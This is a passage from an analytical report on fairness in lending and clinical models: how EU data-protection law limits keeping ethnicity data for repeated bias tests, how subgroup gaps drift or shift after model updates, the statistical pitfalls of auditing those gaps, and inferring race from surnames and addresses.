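Consent has one advantage over Article 4a that bears directly on deletion. The deletion condition applies to processing under Article 4a, not to data that people have agreed to provide for another purpose. If applicants consented to a three-year monitoring programme, the third party could probably keep their answers for three years, subject to the GDPR's general limits on storage. So EU law does not rule out lasting records of ethnicity for monitoring, but it makes them depend on the free choice of the people they describe. (Inferring ethnicity from surnames does not avoid the ban, since the Court of Justice has held that it also covers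 data that reveals a special category indirectly.)

### Guidelines and standards

In January 2026 the EDPB and EDPS wrote that the EDPB and the Commission were preparing joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act, due later that year. Guidelines can show companies which reading the authorities intend to apply, and for most companies this matters more than a court case years away. But guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, and they cannot create exceptions to the ban beyond those in the legislation.

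Member states had asked for more guidance. Portugal asked whether the Commission would issue guidelines on how to assess strict necessity and how companies could demonstrate their safeguards. Ireland, Belgium and the Netherlands wanted recitals explaining when systems outside the high-risk class would justify the use of sensitive data. The final recital gives one example, a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences, but does not address repeated testing.

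Technical standards could give "corrected" a more definite meaning. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write specifications for data governance, including procedures for detecting and addressing bias. A good standard could explain how to measure a subgroup gap, how large a sample to use and when to test again. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the AI Act requirements that the standard covers, but the standard could not make the processing lawful under the GDPR.

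The standards are also late, which is one reason legislators postponed the high-risk duties. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist for recruitment systems. They find that the Act still offers providers limited practical guidance. The Commission's forthcoming template for monitoring plans will be voluntary, because the Omnibus removed its power to impose a binding one.

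### How other jurisdictions deal with repeated testing

The EU permits the use of this data but requires its deletion, while other jurisdictions have different rules. In the United States, the federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to collect this information so that regulators can look for discrimination. Lenders may also ask as part of a "self-test" of their compliance. Outside these exceptions, car lenders have no record of their applicants' race to delete, and they have often estimated it from names and addresses.

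Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated tools to select candidates unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group, then divides it by the rate of the most successful group. By this method, our lender's first model, which approved 49% of one group and 64% of the other, would score 0.77. The law requires the employer to publish a summary of the results, but not to correct a low score or collect data on race that it lacks.

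Colorado's 2024 AI law required companies using high-risk systems to assess the systems' impact at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. The state repealed this requirement in 2026.

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, comes closest to settling the lender's question. Its Data Protection Act 2018 permits organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation where this is necessary for "identifying or keeping under review" equality of opportunity or treatment between groups. "Keeping under review" clearly covers repeated checks, and no rule requires deletion at the first correction. As safeguards, organisations may not use the data to make decisions about particular individuals or process it in a way likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and anyone may give written notice that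 an organisation must stop processing their data. The general limit on storage still applies, so a British lender could not keep ethnicity data indefinitely, but it could test its unchanged model again in October without having to argue that the law allowed a second round.

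## Does a corrected system stay corrected when the population changes?

A corrected system does not reliably stay corrected when the population changes. A frozen model applies the same rule to every applicant, but a subgroup gap also depends on who applies and whether they repay. Both can change after the lender has deleted its ethnicity data. Davis and colleagues coined the term "fairness drift" for this problem in a 2025 study of surgical models for US veterans. How often drift does serious harm is less clear, because much of the evidence comes from simulations and the best field study measures a gap between cheap and expensive homes, not between protected groups.

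### How a gap moves while the model stands still

Suppose the lender's corrected model approves 70% of group B's applicants with steady incomes and 40% of those with variable incomes, such as freelancers and seasonal workers. In March, 60% of the group's applicants have steady incomes, so the model approves 58% of the group (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40). Then a large employer closes, and by October only 40% have steady incomes. The model now approves 52% (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40). If group A's rate is still 60%, the gap has grown from 2 points to 8, even though the model would give an identical application the same decision in October as in March.

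*FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) calls this kind of change data drift, meaning that the data a model receives in use comes to differ from its training data. It distinguishes this from concept drift, in which the relationship between the features and the outcome changes. For example, if a new law made clients pay freelancers on time, more people with variable incomes could repay a loan. The frozen model would still score a variable income as a risk and approve the same 40%. The approval gap would not change, but more of the people the model rejected would have repaid, so the true-positive rate in group B would fall. The lender could easily miss this even if it still had the ethnicity data, because it can't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

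Relationships of this kind shift in real data. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) found in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* that the links between risk factors and later arrest differed between birth cohorts. They conclude that models relying on such factors are prone to "systematic and substantial error".

A system's own decisions can also change the data it later receives. Suppose the lender's model uses a credit score that rises by 10 points when a borrower repays and falls by 50 after a default. In the March figures, 93.3% of approved borrowers in group A repay and 89.7% in group B. Approved borrowers' scores therefore rise by an average of 6 points in group A and 3.8 in group B, so the gap between the groups is wider when they next apply. *FairSense* (2025) describes a similar loop, in which a lending model with equal approval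 rates at deployment becomes unfair as one group's scores decline.

The evidence for such loops comes largely from simulation. As *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, historical data do not contain the effects of a new system's decisions, so researchers start from real figures and assume a rule for what happens next. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) draws 500,000 applicants from the real distribution of FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, and then moves each score by a set amount after a repayment, a default or a rejection. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* leaves a rejected applicant's score unchanged. If rejection lowers scores, the group with more rejections falls further behind, but if it leaves scores unchanged, it protects some people from the damage of a default. These simulations show that a loop is possible, but the size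 of the drift depends on the assumed rule.

### Which gaps move

A change in the population can move one gap without changing another. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work this out for the case where the share of people with a good outcome changes, perhaps by different amounts in different groups, but people with a given outcome in a given group look the same as before. In the lender's case, fewer members of group B would repay than in March, but incomes and credit histories look the same as they did then among those who would repay, and also among those who would not.

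A group's approval rate is

approval rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

where π is the share of the group that would repay, TPR is the true-positive rate, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the approval rate among people who would not repay. Under this assumption a frozen model's TPR and FPR cannot change, so only π moves. In March, group B had a π of 0.65, a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.17, which gives 58%. If π falls to 0.55, the approval rate drops to just under 52%. The approval gap is again about 8 points, but the model still approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in both groups.

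The change in incomes has a different effect. Suppose that in March 75% of group B's steady earners and 50% of its variable earners would repay, and that the model approved 84% of the creditworthy steady earners and 71% of the creditworthy variable earners. These figures are consistent with the March totals. When the mix of incomes shifts, the group's true-positive rate falls from 80% to 77.5%. The table compares the two cases, with group A unchanged.

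| Gap between the groups | March | Income mix shifts in group B | Fewer in group B would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 2 points | 8 points | 8.3 points |
| True-positive rate | none | 2.5 points | none |
| Share of approved who repay | 3.7 points | 3.9 points | 8.3 points |

Only the first case leaves creditworthy members of group B with a worse chance of a loan than they had in March, but a lender that monitored only approvals could hardly tell the two cases apart.

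Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a model which predicts better than chance cannot, in general, give two groups equal approval rates both before and after such a change. Each group's approval rate is linear in π, with a slope of TPR − FPR. For the lender the slopes are 0.67 in group A and 0.63 in group B, so equal rates would stay equal only if 0.67 times the change in π in group A matched 0.63 times the change in group B. A recession that lowered π by 10 points in both groups would come close to meeting this condition, and would shrink the lender's gap from 2 points to 1.6. The gap opens when a recession hits one group harder.

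Their result favours equal true-positive rates as a target for anyone who expects this kind of change, but the lender can only estimate those rates.

### Frozen values in a moving housing market

*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) measures drift in the field against real sale prices. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, taxes homes in proportion to the values its assessor assigns. The assessor revalues a third of the county each year, so values generally carry over for three years while the market moves. A fair system would value every home at the same share of its price, but the county had long valued cheap homes at a higher share than expensive ones.

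Liu summarises this as a price gradient, the slope of the log ratio of assessed value to sale price against the log of the price. A gradient of zero means that cheap and expensive homes have the same ratio. Chicago's gradient in 2020 was about −0.43. If one home sold for 2.7 times as much as another, its ratio was about 35% lower. (Some of this is an artefact: a home that happens to sell for an unusually low price looks over-assessed, even if the assessor valued it correctly.)

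The county replaced its local regressions and undocumented manual adjustments with a single machine-learning system, which reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu compared the change in each area's gradient at its revaluation with changes elsewhere in the county over the same period. In Chicago the new system removed about half the gradient, an average improvement of 0.216 over two years. This would lower the annual tax bill on a $200,000 home by about $660 relative to one selling for $543,000. The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests, because there are only three areas to compare. The p-value is 0.03 when the analysis also accounts for neighbourhood racial composition and 0.08 when it does not.

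The suburbs showed no detectable gain when the system arrived. In the north, the old values were already fairly accurate and left little to correct. The south had been as unequal as Chicago, with a gradient of −0.46 in 2017, but the market had moved first. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. By 2020, with the 2017 values still in force, the gradient had moved to −0.38. (Liu also attributes part of the missing gain to the new values themselves, which followed a price boom that was just ending.)

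In a hypothetical example, an assessor values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $400,000, so the ratios of assessed value to price are 120% and 100%. If the cheaper home's price then rises by 30% and the more expensive one's by 10%, while the assessed values stay the same, the ratios become 92% and 91%, and the inequality almost disappears.

That drift was favourable, but Liu's appendix also records unfavourable drift under values set by the new system. The northern gradient worsened from −0.21 in 2022 to −0.30 in 2025, just before the next revaluation, and Chicago's worsened from −0.20 in 2021 to −0.26 in 2024. On these figures, Chicago lost nearly a third of its improvement in three years. The northern change is clearly larger than the statistical noise, but the Chicago and southern changes are not much larger than the standard errors of the estimates. However, the differences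 between southern neighbourhoods shrank much more sharply than the southern gradient did, and uneven price growth should show most in those differences.

Liu's result on race is separate from the result on home prices, which are not a protected attribute. Among equally priced Chicago homes before the reform, those in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had lower assessment ratios, which favoured their owners. The reform seems to have weakened this link, but the estimate is imprecise, and similar shifts appeared at several other revaluations. The figures for drift under frozen values cover only price, so they do not show whether a racial gap opened or closed.

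Applying Liu's findings to the lender also calls for caution because Cook County's assigned values were fixed. A three-year-old valuation misses any later rise in price, whereas the lender's frozen model scores each new applicant on current information, so its scores can reflect a lost job. The closer parallel in lending to the county's valuations is an interest rate fixed when the borrower signs.

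### Evidence on protected and other social groups

Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, used German employment records from 2010 to 2016 to predict whether newly unemployed people would stay unemployed for more than a year. They trained a new model on each year's records and tested it on the next year's, keeping the features and settings the same. Overall accuracy held steady, but the gap between non-Germans and Germans in false-negative rates (the share of future long-term unemployed people whom the model missed) grew considerably. Anyone monitoring only overall accuracy would have missed this change. The researchers could see it because the records included citizenship, which is not one of the GDPR's special categories.

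The study used data on real people and their unemployment, but its models were built for research, and no job centre used them to make decisions in the study. The researchers also retrained the models every year, so the result does not establish how much of the growth would have occurred without retraining.

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (Shivogo, 2025) is closer to the lender's business, but its recession is simulated. The study uses lending data for 2015 to 2024 from an unnamed source, and the simulation raises unemployment from about 5% to over 15% in 2020 and 2021. Across the test years, the approval gap by race ranged from about 1 to 3 points and the true-positive-rate gap from 1 to 8, with the largest shifts during the recession. These models were also retrained each year. They identified very few of the borrowers who defaulted, which suggests that they rejected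 few applicants and left little room for an approval gap to grow.

A change of a point or two may be noise. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, explain that sampling error inflates the measured size of a gap, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from cancelling out. In one of their examples, a model treats two groups identically, but an audit of 500 people from one and 2,000 from the other measures a gap of almost 2 points on average. With 1,000 applicants from each group in both March and October, the lender's estimate of the change between the two tests has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The rise it measured, from 2 points to 8, is therefore about the smallest change it could detect, even if it knew everyone's true ethnicity.

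### What "corrected" can mean

Because the gap can change in all these ways, a lender can call a particular model "corrected" only for a given population and date, and only by the measure the lender chose.

The lender would do better to treat the 8-point gap in October as a new bias with its own cause, which also gives it its best case for a second round under Article 4a. The gap does not prove that the March correction failed or that the lender deleted its data too soon.

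*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) proposes a more demanding definition, under which a classifier is fair if its behaviour does not change when the population changes in socially relevant ways, such as in the composition of protected groups. By that standard, the lender's model was arguably already unfair in March, since a plausible shift in incomes was enough to open an 8-point gap. The definition is attractive because it takes future changes into account. But if fairness is measured by approval rates, Asiaee and Aryan's proof means that hardly any useful model could stay fair under every change, so someone would have to specify which changes count.

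The lender can still use part of this definition by reweighting the March data before deleting it, to see what would happen if only 40% of group B had steady incomes. It would then learn of the 8-point gap in advance. This works only for changes the lender thinks of, and it assumes the model would keep approving the same share of each income type.

### Stable gaps and the timing of tests

A defender of strict deletion could reply that a population can change without affecting groups unequally. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* found large differences in arrest patterns between birth cohorts but no significant interaction with race or gender. A tool trained on an older cohort could therefore be wrong about younger people without being more wrong about one racial group than another. This finding, the proof about true-positive rates and the favourable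 drift in Cook County's southern suburbs are together enough to reject the idea that every correction decays. But the lender still cannot assume that its own correction has lasted. In Cook County, the south improved while values were frozen and the north later got worse, and no one could have known which was happening without measuring.

Stability can also be a problem, because people continue to bear the effects of any gap between groups that persists. The U.S. Department of Justice repeatedly checks PATTERN, its tool for predicting reoffending among federal prisoners, by race and ethnicity. Two reports on the same version found that it predicted well in all five groups examined, but that its predictions did not work in the same way for each group.

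If gaps move at irregular times, a yearly test may come too late in one period and be unnecessary in another. Liu therefore suggests timing audits by market movements, whereas current audit laws mostly time them by the calendar or by changes to the system. In Cook County, anyone with the sales records can compare assessed values with sale prices between revaluations, and a full audit could be triggered if the ratio of the two diverges between cheap and expensive areas. Liu offers this as a way to think about the problem and has not shown that it works better than a fixed schedule.

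The proposal also suits a lender that has deleted its ethnicity data, because watching the market requires no protected attributes. The lender can track the share of applicants with variable incomes, its overall approval rate and local unemployment. A marked change in these would give it a concrete reason to suspect bias and test again.

But totals can obscure a gap between groups. In the lender's example, the overall approval rate falls only from 59% to 56%, which could have many explanations. Suppose instead that the model approves steady earners at the same rate in both groups, and does the same for variable earners, but steady jobs move from group B to group A. Group A's approval rate rises to 66% and group B's falls to 52%. The gap is now 14 points, but no alarm goes off because the overall rate stays at 59% and the share of variable incomes does not change. A lender that relied on market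 signals would still need occasional scheduled tests by ethnicity.

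## What happens to subgroup gaps when the model is updated?

An update can narrow a subgroup gap, widen it or leave it unchanged, and the new model's overall accuracy does not show which. Providers usually update a model because its predictions have got worse overall. They then choose the correction that most improves average performance, which mostly reflects the largest group.

### Why the largest group dominates the fit

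Suppose 90% of the lender's borrowers belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the model predicts that 10% of each group will default. After a downturn, 14% of group A default, but still 10% of group B. The overall rate is now 13.6%, so the lender adds 3.6 points to everyone's predicted risk. The prediction for group A is then 0.4 points too low instead of 4. The prediction for group B, which had been right, is now 3.6 points too high, so some of its creditworthy members will lose loans.

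If the downturn hits group B instead, the overall default rate rises only to 10.4%. The lender may not notice. If it does, it adds 0.4 points to everyone's predicted risk, which still leaves group B's prediction 3.6 points too low.

Most training methods tend to favor larger groups because they minimize the average error over all records. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a model that must predict a single number for everyone. If half the people have the value −1 and half have +1, the number with the smallest average squared error is 0, which is equally wrong for both groups. If 90% have the value −1, the best number is −0.8, with a squared error of 0.04 for the large group and 3.24 for the small one. With absolute instead of squared errors, the best number is −1 whenever the −1 group is larger,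 even by one person, so the smaller group has no influence on the prediction.

The conflict between groups arises only when a model applies the same rule to people who differ in ways the rule doesn't account for. A flexible model can fit both groups if it has informative features and plenty of records from each.

Repeated retraining can widen a small gap between groups. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size and a classifier that was about equally accurate for both. They assumed that users leave in proportion to the errors they suffer, and that the provider retrains on those who remain. By chance, one group lost a few more users, so the next model fitted that group slightly worse and more of its users left. After 500 rounds, the training data contained almost nobody from that group. Rejected loan applicants drop out of a lender's repayment records in a similar way, though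 it is the lender who excludes them.

Hashimoto and colleagues also propose a training method that needs no group data. It minimises the error on the worst mix of records within a set distance of the real mix, which gives more weight to people the model predicts badly. The provider must assume a minimum size for the smallest group, and the resulting guarantee is weak if people differ as much within groups as between them. A lender that had deleted its ethnicity data could still train its model this way, but it could not measure the gap afterwards.

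### Ten years of surgical predictions

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) listed fairness drift among the unsolved problems of maintaining hospital models. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) then measured it in 1,739,666 surgical cases from the US veterans' health system between 2013 and 2023.

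Davis and colleagues built three models, patterned on a widely known surgical risk calculator, to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. They trained the models on cases from 2013, without race or ethnicity as inputs, and evaluated them every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

One copy of each model was left unchanged. For the other copy, a drift detector tracked calibration across all patients and raised an alert when calibration worsened. A statistical test then determined the mildest adequate correction, from no change to reshaping the model's whole scale of predicted risks. These updates were recalibrations, which adjust a model's outputs without retraining it. Over the ten years, the mortality model received two, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. The procedure did not use race or sex, which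 reflects current practice in hospitals.

The results differ by outcome, by group and by measure:

| Model and gap | Frozen model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, accuracy, Black and White patients | Gap grew | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Readmission, accuracy, Black and White patients | Gap stable | Gap stable |
| Readmission, accuracy, women and men | Gap grew | Gap returned nearly to its original size |
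| Mortality, accuracy, women and men | Gap grew | Gap grew less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy, women and men | Gap grew | No detectable difference from the frozen model |
| Pneumonia, calibration, women and men | Gap narrowed | Gap stable, and wider than the frozen model's in later years |

The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. Recalibration raised accuracy in both groups but did not close the gap between them. In 2013 the model was 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients, so the faster decline probably erased that difference and then made the model less accurate for Black patients than for White patients.

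The same model's calibration gap between women and men narrowed, while its accuracy gap widened. Davis and colleagues measured calibration error as the average distance between the predicted risk and the rate at which patients developed pneumonia. The calibration gap narrowed only because the frozen model's error grew among men and held steady among women. Recalibration helped men more than women, which restored the gap. A hospital that looked only at the calibration gap would prefer the frozen model, even though it was worse for men and no better for women.

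Davis and colleagues think men's numbers probably explain this result, since the data held 1,580,989 cases involving men and 158,677 involving women. They did not test the explanation. (They also write in their discussion that the updates eased the pneumonia model's accuracy gap between the sexes, but their own test found no such effect, with a p-value of about 0.75.)

Recalibrating the readmission model brought the accuracy gap between women and men almost back to its 2013 level, but this is a doubtful gain for women. In 2013 the model was 9.6 points more accurate for women and raised fewer false alarms among them, yet it caught 13.8 points fewer of the women who would return to hospital than of the men. Recalibration also lowered the share of future readmissions that the model caught among all patients to below its 2013 level, whereas that share had risen in the frozen model.

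Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested many gaps without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter threshold of 0.01, and they judged some trends partly by eye. Racial groups other than Black and White patients were too small to follow by quarter. Rare outcomes provided few cases even among women, who had about 3,700 operations in an average quarter, with fewer than 40 deaths within 30 days. The study is strong evidence that updates have mixed effects on gaps, but weaker evidence about the size of any one effect.

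### Retraining and new kinds of data

Recalibration is a mild form of updating, but providers often retrain the whole model. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of retraining a model that predicts severe high blood sugar in young people with type 1 diabetes. Without retraining, the true-positive-rate gap between the sexes averaged 21 points. Retraining on all past data reduced it to 16, and retraining on only the latest batch reduced it to 13. The average gap between older and younger children was 16 points without retraining, 12 after retraining on all past data, and 17 after retraining on only the latest batch.

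Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on the latest batch consistently amplified disparities, but their figures for sex contradict this. The four datasets also contained only 496 patients in total, and the researchers divided each dataset into six batches of about twenty patients, so much of a 13-point or 21-point gap could be due to chance.

A much larger study shows how an update can hurt a group that nobody thought to define. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, used 78,475 emergency department visits to simulate adding laboratory results to a model that ranks patients by risk of hospital admission. Among patients who had no results yet and were later admitted, the updated model ranked only 4.2% in the highest-risk 20% of all patients, compared with 18.8% for a model retrained on the old inputs. Yet the updated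 model identified more admitted patients overall. In data from a second hospital, Siddappa and colleagues found almost the same loss for patients without results.

Something similar could happen at the lender if it added bank transaction data that only some applicants agreed to share. Applicants without the data would compete with people whose scores had risen. If applicants in group B were less likely to share their data, a gap would open even though the lender had not changed how it treated ethnicity.

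In the hospital study, setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results recovered most or all of the loss with almost no drawback. The hospital already knows who has had a test, so this repair needs no protected attribute. By contrast, *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing procedure for clinical risk models, recalibrates each demographic group separately and then sets a different cut-off for each. A lender that did this by ethnicity would need to know every applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the model, so the method fits badly with a duty to delete that data.

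### Why small samples exaggerate gaps

To find out whether an update helped, an auditor has to compare two gaps, and the usual way of reporting gaps distorts the comparison.

Most audits report how large a gap is but not which group is ahead, so sampling errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out, and the reported gap is too large on average. When the true gap is zero, the average overestimate is about 0.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error. Small groups have larger standard errors, so they show larger gaps even when no true gap exists. Once the true gap exceeds about two standard errors, nearly every sample shows the correct group ahead, and the overestimate almost disappears.

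The problem worsens when an auditor compares many groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that all the common summaries of disparity they examined were biased upward, including the difference between the best-served and worst-served group. They also warn against relying on the bootstrap, a standard way of estimating uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the audit data. Resampling adds more noise to a measure that noise has already inflated, so the bootstrap's intervals can miss the true disparity far more often than they should. Dropping the small groups would avoid the problem but would leave out people who may already be disadvantaged.

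Measured calibration error is also biased upward in small samples. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) tested a well-calibrated model of deaths after heart attacks. The model's measured calibration error averaged 1.3 percentage points in samples of 500 patients but 0.44 points in samples of 32,000. The paper's best correction removed between half and two-thirds of the bias in simulations where the true error was zero, but it sometimes overcorrected when a model was miscalibrated.

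In their surgical study of veterans, Davis and colleagues used the measure that Sadatsafavi and colleagues examined. Because the study included about ten times as many men as women, it probably overstated women's calibration error more than men's. Women's share of operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5% over the period, which would shrink the overstatement and make the gap seem to narrow. This may explain part of the narrowing, but not the deterioration among men.

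### Whether an auditor can tell that an update helped

The lender could compare its old model's gap in March with its new model's gap in October, but the applicants may also have changed in between. Ceross and Zhu remove this difficulty by having both models score the same people. In each reporting period the auditor draws a fresh sample whose groups and true outcomes are known, and which played no part in training the models or deciding on updates. The target is the change in the absolute gap, averaged over T periods:

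D = (1/T) × Σ (|gap of the updated model| − |gap of the frozen model|)

A negative D means that updating reduced the average gap. Sampling error inflates both terms of D, but not equally. For example, if the frozen model has a true-positive rate of 50% in both groups, and the updated model has 50% in one and 55% in the other, D is +5 points. With 500 people with the relevant outcome from the smaller group and 2,000 from the larger, the measured gap averages 1.99 points for the frozen model instead of zero, and 5.04 for the updated model instead of 5. The estimate of D therefore averages about +3 points. With 25 and 100 people, it averages less than +1 point.

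Averaging over more periods of the same size does not correct the error. With ten periods, random variation falls by about two-thirds, but the estimates still center on 3 instead of the true value of 5. In this example, only 12% of Ceross and Zhu's standard bootstrap intervals contained the true value. Even so, 58% of the audits correctly showed that the gap had grown, and none led to a wrong conclusion.

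The choice of interval also affects the direction of change an audit reports. Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 audits of simulated updating histories, with 1,250 people in each of ten periods. They counted a result as a reduction only if the whole interval lay below −0.5 points, and as an increase only if it lay above +0.5. They first used percentile intervals, which take the middle 95% of the bootstrap results, and then "basic" intervals, which reflect the percentile interval around the estimate. For example, an estimate of −2 with a percentile interval from −3.4 to +0.2 has a basic interval from −4.2 to −0.6. Switching to the basic interval changes this result from inconclusive to a reduction, although the data and the interval's width stay the same.

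| | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive | 1,919 | 1,581 |

Thirteen of the 43 wrong conclusions were false reductions, the error most likely to reassure a provider that has made things worse. Among the audits that reached a conclusion, the error rate rose from under 4% to about 10%. A provider that chose its interval after seeing the results could often get the conclusion it wanted, so it should set the method and the margin beforehand.

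Even with the basic interval, almost four in five audits were undecided. The simulations cover one kind of model in settings that Ceross and Zhu selected, so they do not establish how often real audits would fail. But the simulated audits rarely reached a decision with 12,500 labelled people each, which is more than many companies could collect.

Even when a gap is correctly measured as shrinking, the error rate for one of the groups can rise. Ceross and Zhu found this using US census data on employment. When every record counted equally, updating the model reduced the average false-positive-rate gap between Black and White people by 0.7 points, but the false-positive rate for Black people rose by 0.6 points. When the researchers weighted the records to represent the population, the gap grew by 0.5 points. They therefore recommend reporting each group's rates under both models alongside the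 change in the gap.

### Why each update needs new people

The lender's March results describe the old model's decisions. The lender may keep the totals, 600 approvals in group A and 580 in group B, but they cannot show how many people in each group a new model would approve. To find out, the lender must run the new model on individual applications and know each applicant's group. After deletion it still has the applications but not the groups, so each update requires a new set of people whose ethnicity the lender knows.

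To measure how an update changes the approval-rate gap between ethnic groups, an organization needs only to ask a sample of recent applicants for their ethnicity, score them with both the old and new models, and compare the results before releasing the update. So it should keep a working copy of the old model.

Scoring the same people with both models also makes a modest sample more useful, because people who get the same result from both don't affect the measured change. Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants from each group and the two models give different results for 5% of them. If the lender keeps track of whether each gap is positive or negative, it can measure the change to within about plus or minus 2 points. With separate samples in March and October, the margin was about 6 points.

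Error rates are much harder to compare. To get the 500 creditworthy people from group B and 2,000 from group A in Ceross and Zhu's example, the lender would need about 770 applicants from B and 2,860 from A, and it would have to learn whether the ones it rejected would have repaid. For a surgical complication that affects 1% of patients, finding 500 cases among women, the smaller group in the veterans' health system, would take 50,000 operations, which the system would need more than three years to perform. Davis and colleagues suggested in 2022 that small hospitals might monitor models jointly through existing health-record exchange networks. In the EU, Article 4a's ban on passing special-category data to others would limit such cooperation.

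In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) offer a possible way to avoid collecting new data. The provider tells the auditor which models it might switch to, and the auditor identifies those that would leave the approval-rate gap unchanged. Ajarra and Basu prove that the auditor can do this for any finite list of candidates. The lender could arrange this audit in March, before deleting its ethnicity data, and later choose only from the models the auditor identified.

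That could work for a simple recalibration, because the lender can list the possible settings in advance. It is less useful for a model that will be trained on data that does not yet exist. The guarantee also assumes that the population stays the same, but lenders often update a model because the population has changed.

How much this interferes with deletion depends on how often the provider updates the model. The surgical models needed between two and six recalibrations in ten years. A lender on a similar schedule would hold no ethnicity data for most of the decade, but one that retrained every month would collect it almost constantly.

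A deployer may not control when its model is updated. Davis and colleagues noted in 2022 that licences can prevent hospitals from adjusting the models they buy, so updates come from the models' owners. A bank that buys its credit model is in the same position. It can test an update properly only if the software company announces it early enough for the bank to ask applicants for their ethnicity, and keeps the old version available for comparison.

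## Can inferred attributes replace the deleted data?

A lender can use inferred attributes to detect that a gap between groups may have opened, but they often measure the gap badly, and EU law probably treats them much like the data the lender had to delete. After deleting its ethnicity data in March, the lender still holds every applicant's name and address, because it needs them to run the loans. It can use these to estimate each applicant's ethnicity without asking. Some of the estimates will be wrong, and the accuracy of the measured gap depends heavily on whether the errors are related to who gets a loan.

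### How surname and address inference works

The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which American researchers developed to study racial differences in health care. It starts from the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjusts for where the person lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula as

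P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

where r is the group, s the surname and g the area, and the sum runs over all groups. P(r | s) comes from census tables of surnames. P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area, which is not the same as the group's share of the area's residents.

Suppose 70% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 30% to group A. She lives in a district that is home to 1% of the country's group B and 3% of its group A. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 for B and 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009 for A. Dividing each product by their sum gives a 44% chance that she belongs to B and a 56% chance that she belongs to A, whereas her surname alone made B more likely.

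Multiplying the two numbers is correct only if surname and place are unrelated within each group. Relatives who share a surname and live near one another break this assumption, and so do broad categories. For example, the US census counts people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino origin as one Asian group, but *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) points out that an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than others in the group to live in the East. The paper still finds the probabilities broadly accurate and well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of people given a 70% chance of belonging to a group do belong to it.

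American regulators began using BISG to check lenders that are not allowed to ask applicants about race. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in a case against the car lender Ally, which settled for $98 million. By 2016 the bureau had also brought cases against the bank Fifth Third and the finance arms of Honda and Toyota. Critics objected that a statistical guess was too weak a basis for such penalties, and Republican staff of a House committee called it "junk science". In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to claims about unintended disparities, the kind of claim behind the car-loan cases. State insurance regulators, however, have become more open to inferring race. Regulators in Colorado, in draft testing rules, and in New York, in guidance to insurers, both contemplate inferring it where insurers have no record of it.

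A European lender would find it harder to infer ethnicity from surnames. France and Germany do not record ethnicity in their censuses, so neither has an official table linking surnames to ethnic groups. Names also carry little information about disability or sexual orientation.

### What labelling errors do to a gap

Suppose that in October the true approval rates are 60% in group A and 52% in group B, because applicants' incomes have changed. The lender gives each applicant the label of the likelier group. Of those labelled A, 90% truly belong to A, and of those labelled B, 80% truly belong to B. If the errors are unrelated to approval within each group, the lender finds

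- labelled A: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 52 = 59.2% approved
- labelled B: 0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 60 = 53.6% approved

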